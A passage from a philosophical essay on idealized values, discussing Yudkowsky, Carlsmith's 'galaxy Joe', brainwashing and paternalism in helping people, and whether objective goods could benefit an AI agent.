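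This also suggests an answer to Sobel's fear that A+ would find ordinary life unbearable. Yudkowsky attributes that reaction to people feeling losses more keenly than equal gains. A judge who ranked whole outcomes, without comparing them to his own superior position, would see improvements in the person's life as the joys they would be for her.

On this approach the cellist keeps his love of playing, because he values it now and no false belief supports it. The woman at the tap keeps hers too. But people's values aren't neatly separated from their beliefs, as Yudkowsky grants. Ana's fear of a dog she knows to be gentle might be classed as either. Current values can also be too narrow. The slave who doesn't yet care about knowledge would judge a life of reading by values he acquired without books, although his wish for a better life in general might count in its favor. And the proposal as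 a whole still allows a person to change through further argument and self-knowledge, so once the machine does more than correct beliefs, we again have to decide which changes to allow.

### Galaxy Joe

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that anything settles that question for us. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light in elaborate patterns. Galaxy Joe says the result is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal to anyone with a human brain. Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a ridiculous mistake. Joe would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but he still has to decide whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned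 into an alien.

Most idealization would be less exotic, but even a book could raise the same problem. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that turns altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist would consider it brainwashing before she read it and eye-opening afterwards. We might distrust any influence that could have persuaded her of anything. But Carlsmith notes that attachments to a home town or a family arise in much this way, since a child who grew up elsewhere would have loved another town. A rule strict enough to rule out all brainwashing could therefore also rule out the same learned desires that Brandt struggled to save.

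We also can't simply let people choose how to be idealized. Carlsmith argues that their actual preferences about this may conflict and, like any others, may be mistaken. Their idealized preferences are no better a guide, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might approve of the brainwashing. Yudkowsky's "would want" is ambiguous between actual and idealized preferences. Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are at most possible advisers. We have to decide how far to trust each one, and that decision partly creates the values we had hoped to discover.

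That seems right about the cellist, who could listen to a version of himself without the cello and ignore the advice. A machine that acted on the advice would take this decision away from him, unless his extrapolated self chose to leave it to him. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues against aiming to build AIs that reflect without limit and then pursue whatever values result. He would focus on safe AIs that follow instructions and help people take the next few steps.

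This wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because such an AI would still have to judge what counts as manipulating someone, often in situations without human precedent. It might foresee that a person's answer will depend on how it explains her options. Velleman's point about different pictures of the same facts would then be a practical difficulty, because the AI would have to choose the picture. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend our concepts to such cases, though we may still care that an AI does it in a way that is "ours".

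He has separate doubts about helping other people by satisfying their idealized preferences. Suppose you could either send him on a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity creates a utopia he will never see. He would want the utopia, and he would be furious if you sent him on the cruise for his own good. So if we help people according to our own idea of what benefits them, we partly impose our will on them. Yet if we satisfy all their idealized preferences, we have to satisfy some terrible ones. If enough sadists wanted someone to suffer in a distant patch of desert, their preferences could outweigh that person's, even though they would never learn whether the suffering happened.

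Carlsmith thinks it is less bad to accept some imposition, while leaning heavily towards what the other person wants. He compares the imposition to a grandmother giving a boy a wildflower guide when he would much rather have an Xbox. This could benefit the cellist. A helper who valued music could buy him new strings because he loves to play, whatever a version of him who had stopped caring would say. But the same freedom would let a helper who thought music was a waste of time buy him something else.

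An AI might also be the one receiving help. *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers the objection that supposed goods wouldn't benefit an AI agent because they would fail to resonate with it. It replies that some believers in objective goods reject the principle behind the objection, and that philosophers disagree about how to formulate it. Its deeper reply is that the worry about alienation was partly meant to prevent paternalism, yet critics would now be using it to overrule an agent that can specify and revise its own idea of its good, based on disputed claims about its inner life. This is a good reply to anyone who asks only whether the agent can care about what it pursues, but it doesn't answer Fanciullo, who requires some positive feeling. On his view, nothing would be good for an AI that felt nothing, however clearly it could describe what it wanted.
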